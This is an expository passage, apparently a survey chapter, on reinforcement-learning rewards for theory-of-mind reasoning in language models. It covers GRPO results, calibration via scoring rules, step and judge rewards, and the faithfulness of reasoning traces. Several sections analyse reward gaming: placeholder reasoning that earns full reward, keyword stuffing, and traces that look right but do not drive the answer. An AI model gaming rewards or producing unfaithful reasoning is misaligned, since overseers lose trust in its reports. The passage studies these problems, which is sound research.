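Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how the reward's effect depends on model size. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, plus 7B-1M, a 7B variant for very long inputs. They used Hi-ToM's script to generate 3,000 questions, 600 for each order from zero (plain facts) to fourth. They kept all the fourth-order questions for testing and trained the models on 2,000 of the others, plus 1,200 questions from ExploreToM.

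The prompt stated two of the conventions that the stored answers depend on. Characters see everything that happens before they leave a room, and they can work out each other's mental states only if they have shared a room or communicated. Hi-ToM's instructions include other conventions, such as that characters tend to lie and tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did. Lu and colleagues left these out, so when a stored answer depends on one of them, a model can learn that convention only from the reward.

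The models wrote 16 answers to each question and went through the training set twice. Training the 7B-1M model took about 12 hours on four graphics processors. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the stored answers, without reasoning traces, and tested both versions. The table gives accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions, which cover all five orders, and on the 600 fourth-order questions they had held back.

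| Model | Hi-ToM: before | Reward training | Fine-tuning | Fourth order: before | Reward training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.33% | 70.83% | 81.00% | 23.83% | 85.83% | 88.17% |
| 1.5B | 40.67% | 79.17% | 80.50% | 25.17% | 89.33% | 86.17% |
| 3B | 39.17% | 81.17% | 87.00% | 27.50% | 88.17% | 92.67% |
| 7B | 52.17% | 83.33% | 87.33% | 28.83% | 82.83% | 94.00% |
| 7B-1M | 40.67% | 84.50% | 86.50% | 17.83% | 94.50% | 93.67% |

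GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 69.00% on Hi-ToM and 46.17% on the fourth-order questions without this training. After training, all five small models scored higher on both. Reward training also raised every model's score on ToMi, which was not in the training set. The 3B model's score rose from 47.78% to 80.18%. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by less than three points.

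The 0.5B model was trained only on questions up to third order, yet it scored 15 points higher on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole. If it were working through four nested beliefs, those questions should have been the hardest, as they were for the untrained model. A shortcut in the stories would explain the reversal, and Zhong and colleagues found one in Hi-ToM.

### When the reasoning collapses

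Lu and colleagues noticed another sign that the small models were not reasoning about beliefs. As the 1.5B model's Hi-ToM accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%, its responses became 88.4% shorter. The 0.5B and 3B models' responses also became much shorter, while the 7B models' responses stayed about the same length. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse.

One of the remaining questions is fourth-order. Five people enter a room where a tomato is in a red envelope. Ella leaves first, and the others move the tomato around and leave in turn. Later, Benjamin privately tells Ella that it is in a blue bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because Gracie doesn't know about the private conversation.

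The trained 7B-1M model went through the characters one by one and answered correctly. The 3B model also answered correctly, but it left Benjamin's view of Ella out of its conclusion. The 1.5B model wrote one sentence about what Gracie thinks Ella thinks, dropping two of the four people, and gave the wrong answer. The 0.5B model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt. It correctly answered the red envelope, so an output like this earns the full 3 points.

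Collapse is possible because the reward accepts any text between the markers, but this does not explain why responses get shorter. The version of GRPO that Lu and colleagues used may be part of the reason. It averages each response's contribution over its tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), so training pushes up the probability of each token in a correct 20-token response ten times as strongly as in a correct 200-token response. Small models may also make more mistakes the longer they reason, in which case short responses would earn more reward. The averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues trained the 7B models with the same formula.

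The larger models also lost a reasoning habit. During training, the 7B model sometimes stopped to recheck the order of events, but it no longer did so by the end. Lu and colleagues suggest that the questions did not require rechecking.

### Is the remaining reasoning any good?

To judge the traces directly, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, rate them from 0 to 10 for logical coherence and for agreement with the facts of the story. The 3B model's ratings rose from 4.7 to 6.2 for coherence and from 3.8 to 5.7 for factual agreement. The 7B-1M model's rose from 5.6 to 6.9 for coherence and from 4.7 to 7.5 for factual agreement. GPT-4o's traces received 7.6 for coherence and 7.0 for factual agreement.

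These ratings suggest that reward training improved the reasoning, but they have weaknesses. GPT-4.1 saw the correct answer before it read each trace, so it may have favoured traces that reached that answer, and the trained models reached it more often. The published ratings also leave out the 0.5B and 1.5B models, which gave the emptiest traces in the tomato example.

High ratings for one quality can also hide weakness in another. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM, other language models rated its reasoning traces 9.8 out of 10 for faithfulness to the story but 1.0 for logical consistency, down from 4.5 before training. A very short trace can rate high on faithfulness because it has little room for invented facts.

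A different test is whether a trace helps another model. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the story, the question and a trained model's trace, and asked it to answer. They also ran the test with the trace's concluding statement removed, because GPT-4o-mini might otherwise just copy it. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test with traces from a 7B model trained on OpenToM or ToMATO. They removed the final answers and gave the traces to the same model as it was before training. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO.

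The traces therefore contained useful information, but removing the last line does not always remove the answer. In the tomato example, the 7B-1M model writes several sentences before its conclusion that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope. A reader could find the answer there even if the surrounding steps made no sense.

The answer reward can give full marks to an output with faulty reasoning. In a ToMi story, Ava leaves the room and Emily then moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. Asked where Emily thinks Ava will look, the trained 3B model correctly answered "basket", but it reasoned that the story does not mention anyone moving the pumpkin, which is false. Sound reasoning can also go unrewarded. In about 15% of the errors that Zhong and colleagues examined in their trained model, the model reasoned soundly but chose the wrong option.

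### Fine-tuning without reasoning

If a model can get these questions right without meaningful reasoning, fine-tuning it to copy the stored answers should work about as well as reward training. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all 3,200 questions scored higher than reward training in 18 of 25 comparisons across five models and five tests, including all five comparisons on Hi-ToM. Fine-tuning on only 800 questions brought the 7B model to 81.67% on Hi-ToM and 88.83% on the fourth-order questions.

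Many of these differences are small, and the results vary a good deal between runs. The 7B-1M model scored 80.50% on Hi-ToM after fine-tuning on 800 questions, 68.00% after 1,600 and 86.50% after 3,200. A gap of two or three points between the methods is therefore too small to show which is better. However, the models did score well on these tests without writing out any reasoning.

Lu and colleagues changed the paper's title accordingly, from *ToM-RL: Reinforcement Learning Unlocks Theory of Mind in Small LLMs* to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They replaced a claim that the models have theory of mind with a question about what the tests measure.

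Zhong and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking on datasets where they had found no shortcuts. In their 2026 experiments with 7B models, reward training with reasoning reached 89.1% on OpenToM, against 83.1% for fine-tuning, and 90.0% on ToMATO, against 87.9%. On ExploreToM, where shortcuts exist, fine-tuning scored slightly higher, 95.8% against 94.3%. They conclude that the choice of data explains most of their disagreement with Lu and colleagues.

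This is plausible, since the ranking reversed within their own experiments. But their starting learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was 20 times higher for reward training than for fine-tuning. The best rate for one method may not suit the other, so fine-tuning might have done better with more carefully chosen settings. Neither group fine-tuned models on good reasoning traces, which would have been a stronger baseline.

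### What a right-or-wrong reward does to uncertainty

The stories in Hi-ToM fully determine the answer, so a model loses nothing by being certain. But when the woman walks to her kitchen cupboard, the scene doesn't show which drink she wants. Suppose a training set contains many identical-looking scenes like this, and the woman wants tea in 60% of them. The model earns 1 point for naming the right drink.

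A model that always answers "tea" earns 0.6 points on average. One that answers "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, matching the true probabilities, earns only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering "tea", and the reward does not distinguish it from a model that knows the woman wants tea. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

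An assistant also needs the probability that its answer is correct. At 60%, it might ask the woman what she would like, while at 99% it could put the kettle on without asking.

### Proper scoring rules

One remedy is to have the model state a probability and to score that probability. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

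The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. If the model gives tea a probability of 0.6, it scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 when the woman wants tea and ln 0.4 = −0.92 when she wants coffee. If she wants tea 60% of the time, its average score is 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.4 × (−0.92) = −0.67. If it instead gives tea a probability of 0.99, it scores ln 0.99 = −0.01 when she wants tea but ln 0.01 = −4.61 when she wants coffee, for an average of −1.85.

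The Brier score uses the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the woman wants tea and 0 if not. If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the model's answer, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The second term is the penalty for uncertainty that no model with the same evidence could avoid.

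| Stated probability of tea | Average right-or-wrong reward for "tea" | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier score (as a negative reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | −1.85 | −0.39 |

### Using them as rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined a scoring rule with the usual answer reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

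$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Damani and colleagues proved that, with this combination, a model can't increase its average reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states *p* as its confidence. For example, "tea" with a confidence of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36, "coffee" with 0.4 gets 0.16, and "trombone" with 0 gets nothing.

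The proof does not work for every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, "tea" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while "trombone" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward for an answer that is clearly wrong. With natural logarithms, this happens whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, which may be common in questions about what people want. The Brier score avoids the problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

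Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time and the average gap was 0.37. With the combined reward, it was right 62.1% of the time and the gap fell to 0.03.

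On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 after training with the combined reward, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 after ordinary reward training. The questions covered facts, mathematics, science and common sense, so the experiment does not show whether calibration would improve as much for questions about people's beliefs and desires.

Others have since extended the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) moves from confidence in one answer towards a distribution over several answers, which would suit cases where two or three motives fit the same behaviour. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains the model's confidence in its reasoning.

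*SanSi* uses a simpler reward, subtracting the probability that the model gave its chosen answer from the usual 1 or 0. Suppose tea is correct 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 0.8. Choosing "tea" then earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and choosing "coffee" earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training lowers the probability of tea. At 0.5, the signs reverse and training raises it. At 0.6, both answers earn 0 on average, so training has no net effect on the probability. In three runs, this reward gave slightly better calibration than supervised training and about the same accuracy.

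Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right answer is known, training can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities. This leads to the same optimum without the random variation that comes from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is needed when training reveals only whether the chosen answer was right, not what the right answer was. It is also useful when the model has to write out its reasoning before stating a probability, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

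### Scores still need an outcome

All these scores compare the stated probability with what turned out to be true. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but for the woman at the cupboard, someone has to specify for each scene whether she wanted tea or coffee, because the scoring rule doesn't supply that answer.

The Brier score also reflects any error in the labels. If every annotator answers "tea" because tea is the likelier drink, the model gets the best score by assigning tea a probability of 100%. Storing every annotator's vote instead of the majority would not help, because the votes are unanimous. Asking annotators for probabilities would bring the model back to 60%, but only if the annotators are well calibrated.

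Labels from the women's own reports would give the right result if those reports were accurate. The labels would be "tea" in 60% of the scenes and "coffee" in the rest, so the model would learn to assign tea a probability of 0.6. A designer with such reports has good reason to score probabilities instead of single answers, because a right-or-wrong reward discards the information in the disagreement between similar cases.

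## Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

An answer reward gives the same score to a model that works out what Sally saw and to one that rambles and ends on "basket". Some designers therefore score the reasoning as well. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026), which deals with reasoning in general, writes the two kinds of reward like this:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = r(s_T) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

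Here a_t is the step the model writes at point t, s_t is the text up to that point, and s_T is the finished output. An outcome reward scores only the finished output, while a process reward scores every step and adds up the scores.

Step scores are most useful on hard questions. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the fourth-order tomato question and gets all of them wrong. When only the final answer is rewarded, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If two of the attempts include the step that Gracie never heard the private conversation, and each gets a point for it, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the model still learns from the question.

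It is hard to decide what counts as a step. In mathematics, a step is usually an equation or an intermediate result. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that systems generally split the text at fixed markers such as "Step 1", which can miss the points where the model made its decision. Reasoning about people has no standard unit, and each of the designs below divides it differently.

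### Naming whose mind the question is about

Zhong and colleagues derived a step reward from their trained model's mistakes. Three PhD students sorted the errors, and about half came from losing track of the person or object in question, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. The researchers therefore required the model to state, for each order of the question, who is doing the thinking and what the thought is about. They call these the agent-of-mind, *a*, and the target, *t*. The role reward is

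$$R_{\text{role}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} [\hat{a}_k = a_k^{*}] \cdot [\hat{t}_k = t_k^{*}]$$

The hats mark the model's answers, the stars mark the correct ones, and K is the order of the question. Each bracket equals 1 if its two sides agree and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 if every pair agrees and 0 if any pair does not.

In "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?", Anne is thinking about Sally at the outer level, and Sally is thinking about the marble at the inner level. A model that ignores Anne and answers the simpler question about Sally still says "basket", because both questions have the same answer. The answer reward misses this mistake, but the role reward catches it:

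| Output | Format | Answer | Roles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs right, "basket" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sally and the marble at both levels, "basket" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pairs right, "box" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last two outputs earn the same total. Each step is scored, but GRPO uses only the total, so it reinforces the correct roles in the third row exactly as much as the wrong answer that follows them.

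The question alone determines the roles, so the labels are easy to produce and hard to dispute. They work for questions about desires as well as beliefs. But a model can earn the role reward without reading the story or working out what Sally saw.

Accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 89.14% to 90.56% on OpenToM and from 90.00% to 91.92% on ToMATO. (The text of the paper gives the OpenToM gain as 1.12 points, but the accuracies it reports differ by 1.42.) If half of the errors on OpenToM were about roles, removing them would have raised accuracy by about 5 points. Zhong and colleagues also replaced GRPO with DAPO, a newer variant, and reached 90.84% on OpenToM and 91.12% on ToMATO without any role reward. So the role reward helped about as much as changing the training algorithm. Some of its benefit may come from the new format, which makes the model write out the roles whether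 or not it gets them right.

The reasoning may have had little room left to improve. On OpenToM, the ordinary answer reward had already raised the logical consistency of the reasoning traces from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10, as rated by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Answer rewards seem to improve reasoning more when the data contain no shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues write that designing a general reward for theory of mind is "not as simple" as it may look. Such a reward would have to cover both questions that tracking can answer and questions that need further reasoning. Their role reward avoids this problem by scoring a step that comes before both.

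### Comparing the steps with an annotated example

A more ambitious design scores the beliefs and desires themselves. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 590 household scenarios from two simulators. In each, an assistant watches people on video and has to help them. In one scenario, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The assistant writes out six layers in order: what it perceives, its beliefs (including beliefs about Alice's beliefs), its desire, its intention, its decision, and a list of actions such as "open(fridge)". Five trained annotators wrote the correct version of all six layers for every scenario.

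The reward, Mind-Reward, compares the model's six layers with the annotators'. Since two people rarely describe a scene in the same words, another language model, Qwen3-Max, first converts both texts into "atomic actions", short statements in a fixed vocabulary. The comparison then uses three measures from the ROUGE family, which researchers originally developed for evaluating summaries:

- **ROUGE-1** measures how many individual statements match.
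- **ROUGE-2** measures how many pairs of neighbouring statements match.
- **ROUGE-L** measures the longest series of matching statements in the same order, allowing gaps.

$$R_{\text{Mind}} = 0.2\,R_1 + 0.3\,R_2 + 0.5\,R_L$$

The model earns another point if all six layers appear in the right order.

This example uses a shortened version of the apple scene with four statements. The first output below gets the crucial belief wrong. The second gets everything right but words two of the beliefs differently.

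| Annotation | Output with a wrong belief | Output with the right beliefs in other forms |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is searching for the apple | Same | Same |
| attribute_belief(Alice, apple on table) | attribute_belief(Alice, apple in fridge) | attribute_belief(robot, Alice believes apple on table) |
| know(robot, apple in fridge) | Same | hold_true_belief(robot, apple in fridge) |
| Fetch the apple from the fridge for Alice | Same | Same |

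The first output matches three of the four statements and one of the three neighbouring pairs, and its longest matching series has three statements. Its reward is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The second matches two statements and no pairs, and its longest matching series has two statements, so its reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The first output gets the higher reward even though it makes no sense as a whole. If Alice believed the apple was in the fridge, she would have no false belief to correct and no reason to wander around.

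The conversion is meant to prevent the second result, and Qwen3-Max is instructed not to use synonyms. But the vocabulary contains overlapping terms, including "know" and "hold_true_belief", so the score depends on the converter choosing the same one each time. The first result occurs because ROUGE counts all statements equally, so a mistake about a false belief at the centre of the scene lowers the score no more than one about a cupboard door. A designer could give more weight to statements about other people's beliefs, but someone would have to decide which of them matter.

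### What Mind-Reward added

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on the annotated reasoning, then used GRPO with Mind-Reward and the format point. They report that the result beat GPT-4o by 12.77 points on decisions and 12.49 on actions. The absolute scores put these gains in perspective:

| System | Beliefs (similarity) | Decisions (similarity) | Actions matched |
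|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.47 | 34.35 | 2.91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 29.21 | 23.79 | 0.15% |
| Mind-Reward only | 27.81 | 24.68 | 0.40% |
| Fine-tuning only | 42.48 | 43.84 | 10.48% |
| Fine-tuning, then Mind-Reward | 46.49 | 47.12 | 15.40% |
| Human participants | 61.81 | 56.66 | 26.26% |

The first two columns measure how close the output is in meaning to the annotation, on a scale up to 100. The last column gives the percentage of the annotators' actions that also appear in the output. GPT-4o matched only 2.91% of these actions. The trained model scored 12.49 points higher but still missed about 85% of them.

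The human scores suggest that the measure causes much of this. Nine trained people watched the same videos and matched only about a quarter of the annotated actions, presumably because someone can be helped to find an apple in many sensible ways. Walking to the fridge and calling Alice over would also help her, but a reward based on one annotated solution penalizes alternatives like this.

Fine-tuning raised the share of matched actions by 10.33 points, and Mind-Reward added another 4.92. Without fine-tuning, Mind-Reward brought almost no improvement. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces sometimes, and the untrained model hardly ever wrote anything close to the annotation.

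It is also unclear how much of the second gain comes from scoring the steps, because the comparison includes no model trained with GRPO on a reward for the final actions alone. Success rate, another of the paper's measures of actions, combines the three ROUGE scores with the same weights as the reward, so a rise in it partly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. GPT-4o also rated whether each layer follows from the one before and whether the reasoning takes the assistant's point of view. These ratings hardly changed, rising from 8.78 to 8.87 out of 10, while the human participants received 8.19.

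### Shuffling the events

A designer can also reward a model for relying on the right evidence, without reading its reasoning. *Reality vs Counterfactual* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to first-person video, such as smart glasses would record, with questions about the wearer's goal, beliefs and next action.

During training, the model answers each question several times after seeing the frames in the right order, and several times after seeing them shuffled. If *p* is the share of correct answers with the ordered video and *p̃* the share with the shuffled one, each correct answer to the ordered version earns a bonus:

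$$r_{\text{mwc}} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > \mu\,\tilde{p} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the marble story, for example, Sally's belief is false if she leaves before Anne moves the marble and true if she leaves afterwards. A model that answers equally well from the shuffled story must be relying on something other than the order of events, such as which objects appear. The idea is attractive because it doesn't reward a model just for writing fluently about beliefs.

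However, the settings Hou and colleagues chose, α = 0.3 and µ = 0.8, undermine it. Suppose the model answers correctly in six of eight attempts with either version of the video. Since 0.75 is greater than 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, it earns the bonus even though shuffling made no difference. It would still earn the bonus with only five correct answers on the ordered video, one fewer than on the shuffled version. Setting µ to 1 would prevent this, but they found that it gave slightly lower accuracy. They attribute this to a trade-off, since a looser condition is noisier but rewards the model more often.

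A second problem in the formulas is that the bonus goes to every correct answer to a question. It therefore only widens the gap between right and wrong answers, and GRPO cancels out the wider gap. If five of eight well-formatted answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of +0.77 whether it earns 2 points or 2.3. The bonus can have an effect only when the outputs also differ in format or length, because it makes those differences count for less.

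The results are consistent with shuffling having a small effect or none. Ordinary GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 150 test questions from 54.67% to 82.67%, and the full method reached 84.67%, which is three more correct answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method scored higher on beliefs (82% versus 74%) and next actions (78% versus 76%) but lower on goals (94% versus 98%). One would expect this pattern if order matters most for beliefs. But the full method also adds a small reward for correct answers of moderate length, so the three extra correct answers may not be due to the shuffling.

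Doubling α to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 82.00% with µ at 0.8 and to 79.33% with µ at 1. Hou and colleagues conclude that a large bonus interferes with the accuracy reward. But α should matter little under GRPO, so differences between training runs are at least as likely to explain the drop. On 120 questions from another video dataset, the model trained with the full method answered 69 correctly, and the one trained with ordinary GRPO answered 63.

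A clearer test would use shuffled video to compare the model trained with the contrastive reward to the one trained without it. If the reward works, shuffling should reduce the first model's performance more.

### Rewarding the length of the reasoning

*From Stimuli to Minds* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a psychological distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slow, analytical ones. In one of its examples, Mrs. Li's son tells her that he has become captain of the college football team. She is probably proud, and a model needs little reasoning to infer this. If the story adds that she worries about how he will balance football with his studies, the answer changes to "worried", and the model has more to consider.

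They trained models on about 3,280 real accounts of people's experiences, which psychology students had labelled for 58 variables such as hope, pride and anger at the government. A language model turned the labels into questions and answers. The reward for reasoning, which they call bilateral, is a fixed bonus for outputs that meet two conditions:

- The answer is better than the average of recent answers.
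- The output is either clearly shorter or clearly longer than the average of recent outputs.

Suppose recent outputs average 200 words and the thresholds are 20% either side. A good answer earns the bonus at 120 words or at 300, but not at 200. Feng and colleagues intend the model to learn to be brief on easy questions and thorough on hard ones. The averages come from a store of recent training batches, so the standard rises as the model improves. A separate term is meant to penalize repeated phrases. (As printed, it carries two minus signs, so the formula would reward repetition, which is presumably a slip.)

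This reward never checks whether a step is true. It also measures answer quality crudely, by counting the words the answer shares with the stored one. If the stored answer is "proud", then "not proud" scores 0.67, while "delighted for her son" scores 0.

Even so, the paper has the most useful comparison of reward designs in this group, because it tests several on the same questions at three model sizes. The table gives the average word-overlap score out of 100:

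| Reward | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 29.23 | 34.46 | 35.04 |
| Plus a bonus for length | 28.63 | 34.41 | 35.14 |
| Plus a bonus for brevity | 29.49 | 35.14 | 35.81 |
| Plus length bonus and repetition penalty | 30.37 | 36.32 | 37.39 |
| Bilateral reward | 34.97 | 39.98 | 40.38 |

Rewarding length alone did not help, and rewarding brevity alone helped only slightly. The bilateral reward raised scores by more than 5 points over the basic reward at every model size. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper emotional and moral reasoning, but the scores show only that the answers improved. The simplest explanation is that the models learned when a longer response helps. On a set of 300 questions about unexpected outcomes, the model trained with the bilateral reward wrote short responses to the simple questions and longer ones to the harder questions.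 The length of the other model's responses followed difficulty less closely.

### Language models as judges

In 2026, several groups used another language model to judge whether the reasoning makes sense, which none of the rewards above measures directly. *Social-R1* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check that the reasoning goes through four stages, taken from a 1994 account of social information processing by the psychologists Crick and Dodge. The model being trained must pick out the social cues, interpret them, work out the person's goals, and only then choose a response. It gets less reward if it skips straight to the conclusion. In the rubber duck story, it would first note that Amy moves the duck while Sam watches, then infer that Sam knows where it is but not why she moved it, then recall that he wants it near him, and finally conclude that he dislikes what she did.

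A model could go through all four stages and be wrong at each, so *Social-R1* adds a content reward based on whether the story supports the intermediate inferences. Another reward discourages padding.

*ZenGen* (2026) uses a judge only for open-ended tasks that have no stored answer. The judge looks at five things:

1. whether the model recognizes both stated and implied beliefs
2. whether it identifies where each belief came from
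3. whether it understands how the beliefs relate to one another
4. whether it separates beliefs from facts
5. whether it updates beliefs as events unfold

Training mixes open-ended tasks, which a judge scores, with tasks that have a stored answer, which receive the usual answer reward. According to *ZenGen*, the judge's reward improves the intermediate reasoning, while the answer reward ties the final answer to objective correctness. But each task gets only one of the two rewards, so the open-ended tasks have no stored answer that could be used to catch the judge's mistakes. The answer reward helps on those tasks only if good habits learned on the tasks with stored answers carry over.

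A judge treats "Alice thinks it's on the table" and "Alice doesn't realize David moved it" as compatible, whereas ROUGE would count them as different statements. It can also accept several good ways to help Alice, but the designer has to trust the judge's own theory of mind. GPT-4o answered only 46% of Lu and colleagues' fourth-order questions correctly, so without the solution it could easily approve a bad step in such a question. The example of the woman at the cupboard has no solution to give the judge, which can only assess whether "she wants tea" sounds reasonable. The designer is then back to rewarding what readers would agree on, with a language model as the reader.

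A model may not always need to go through every stage. *Social-R1* requires all four every time, while Feng and colleagues reward a model for answering briefly when it can. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) gives some support to Feng and colleagues' approach. It compared models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models without that training, on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and a broader test called ToMBench. The reasoning models generally did no better, and limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. Asking the other models to reason step by step also helped them, so a moderate amount of reasoning seems to work best.

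### Does the model use what it writes?

The common objection to all rewards for written steps is that a model can learn to write the approved reasoning without using it to reach its answer. Under the role reward, for example, a model could copy "Anne" and "Sally" from the question into the right places and then answer by a rule that ignores both.

There is some evidence that models do not always rely on their written reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that reasoning models largely matched the listed options to find the most likely one, rather than working out an answer from the story. This shows that a model can reason at length about a story and still choose by the options. It does not show that rewards for social steps fail, because these models had not been trained on such rewards. Zhang and colleagues discuss a related case in their own system, where the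 model can misread the opening scene and still help correctly, as long as it knows where the object ended up. A correct action therefore does not prove that the beliefs written above it were correct or had any influence.

The simplest of several safeguards is to reward the final answer as well as the steps, as Zhong and colleagues do, so that a model loses points when well-written reasoning ends in a wrong answer. This doesn't help when the reasoning is well written and the answer is correct, but the model didn't use that reasoning to reach the answer.

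Another approach is to make the reward for style small. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), which trains models to reason about emotions, rewards the use of theory-of-mind vocabulary but gives this a weight of only 0.1, to limit "superficial keyword stuffing". A small weight offers less protection if training uses GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right and otherwise equally good, and two of them also earn the 0.1 for vocabulary. Those two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the vocabulary had been worth a full point. The small weight still keeps style from outranking correctness, but style can become the only thing the model learns from questions it has already mastered.

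*Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* also has a judge look for contradictions in the reasoning, and the content reward in *Social-R1* requires the reasoning to be supported by the story. Both checks make it harder to earn the reward with empty phrases. But they assess only the text of the reasoning, which can be sound and still have no influence on the answer.

Zhong and colleagues instead examined the model's attention, a number that indicates how strongly it draws on each part of its input while writing. For 100 stories, three PhD students marked the sentences that settle the answer, such as the one where a character sees an object move. In 89% of the stories, the three sentences that received the most attention included all the marked ones (or were all marked, when the students had marked more than three). This suggests that the model was using the relevant events. It is weaker evidence that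 the model used its written steps, because it could attend to the right sentences and still ignore its own summary of them. The model in this test had also received only the answer and format rewards.

In their other test, the untrained model answered better after reading the trained model's traces. This shows that the traces help a model that reads them, but not that the trained model needed them for its own answers.

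Editing a trace and checking whether the answer changes would be more direct. A researcher could replace "Sally left before Anne moved the marble" with "Sally watched Anne move the marble" in the model's own reasoning and let it continue from there. If the model now answers "box", the sentence influenced the answer. If it still answers "basket", either the sentence had no effect on the answer or the model corrected the error by rechecking the story, and the text that follows may show which. This applies the idea behind the shuffled video to the model's reasoning.

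How much the objection matters depends on what the designer wants from the traces. If the goal is only to get more questions right, unused reasoning does no harm beyond wasting some computation, and the accuracy figures are the relevant evidence. The objection matters more to someone who reads an assistant's reasoning to find out what it believes about a user. After training has rewarded reasoning for looking right to a judge, reasoning that looks right is weaker evidence of how the assistant reached its conclusion.

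## Rewarding guesses that explain what a person did

The rewards described so far all need a person or another model to state what a character thinks or to approve the reasoning about it. A person's actions, however, can be recorded by a camera or a log. In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues use these records instead of labels. They train a model to guess people's goals and reward each guess according to how well it explains what the person did.

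### Planning in reverse

The reward builds on inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's beliefs and goals by finding those that would make its actions likely. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. It begins with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. An observer who knows how people plan can ask which of these goals would have produced that route.

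This requires a forward model of planning, which predicts actions from a goal. Baker and colleagues used simple mazes. At each step, an agent can stay where it is or move to one of the eight neighbouring squares. Until the agent reaches its goal, each diagonal step adds a penalty of √2 and every other choice adds 1. The agent is noisily rational, as explained earlier, so it usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty but sometimes strays from it.

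Suppose a red object is three squares east of an agent and a blue one is three squares north, with no walls in between, and the agent steps east. If it wants the red object, this step is on the shortest route, which has length 3. If it wants the blue one, the step raises the total distance from 3 to about 4.41. With a rationality level β of 1, the agent takes this step 33.5% of the time if it wants red and 8.2% of the time if it wants blue. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives red a probability of 80%. A second step east raises it to 96%.

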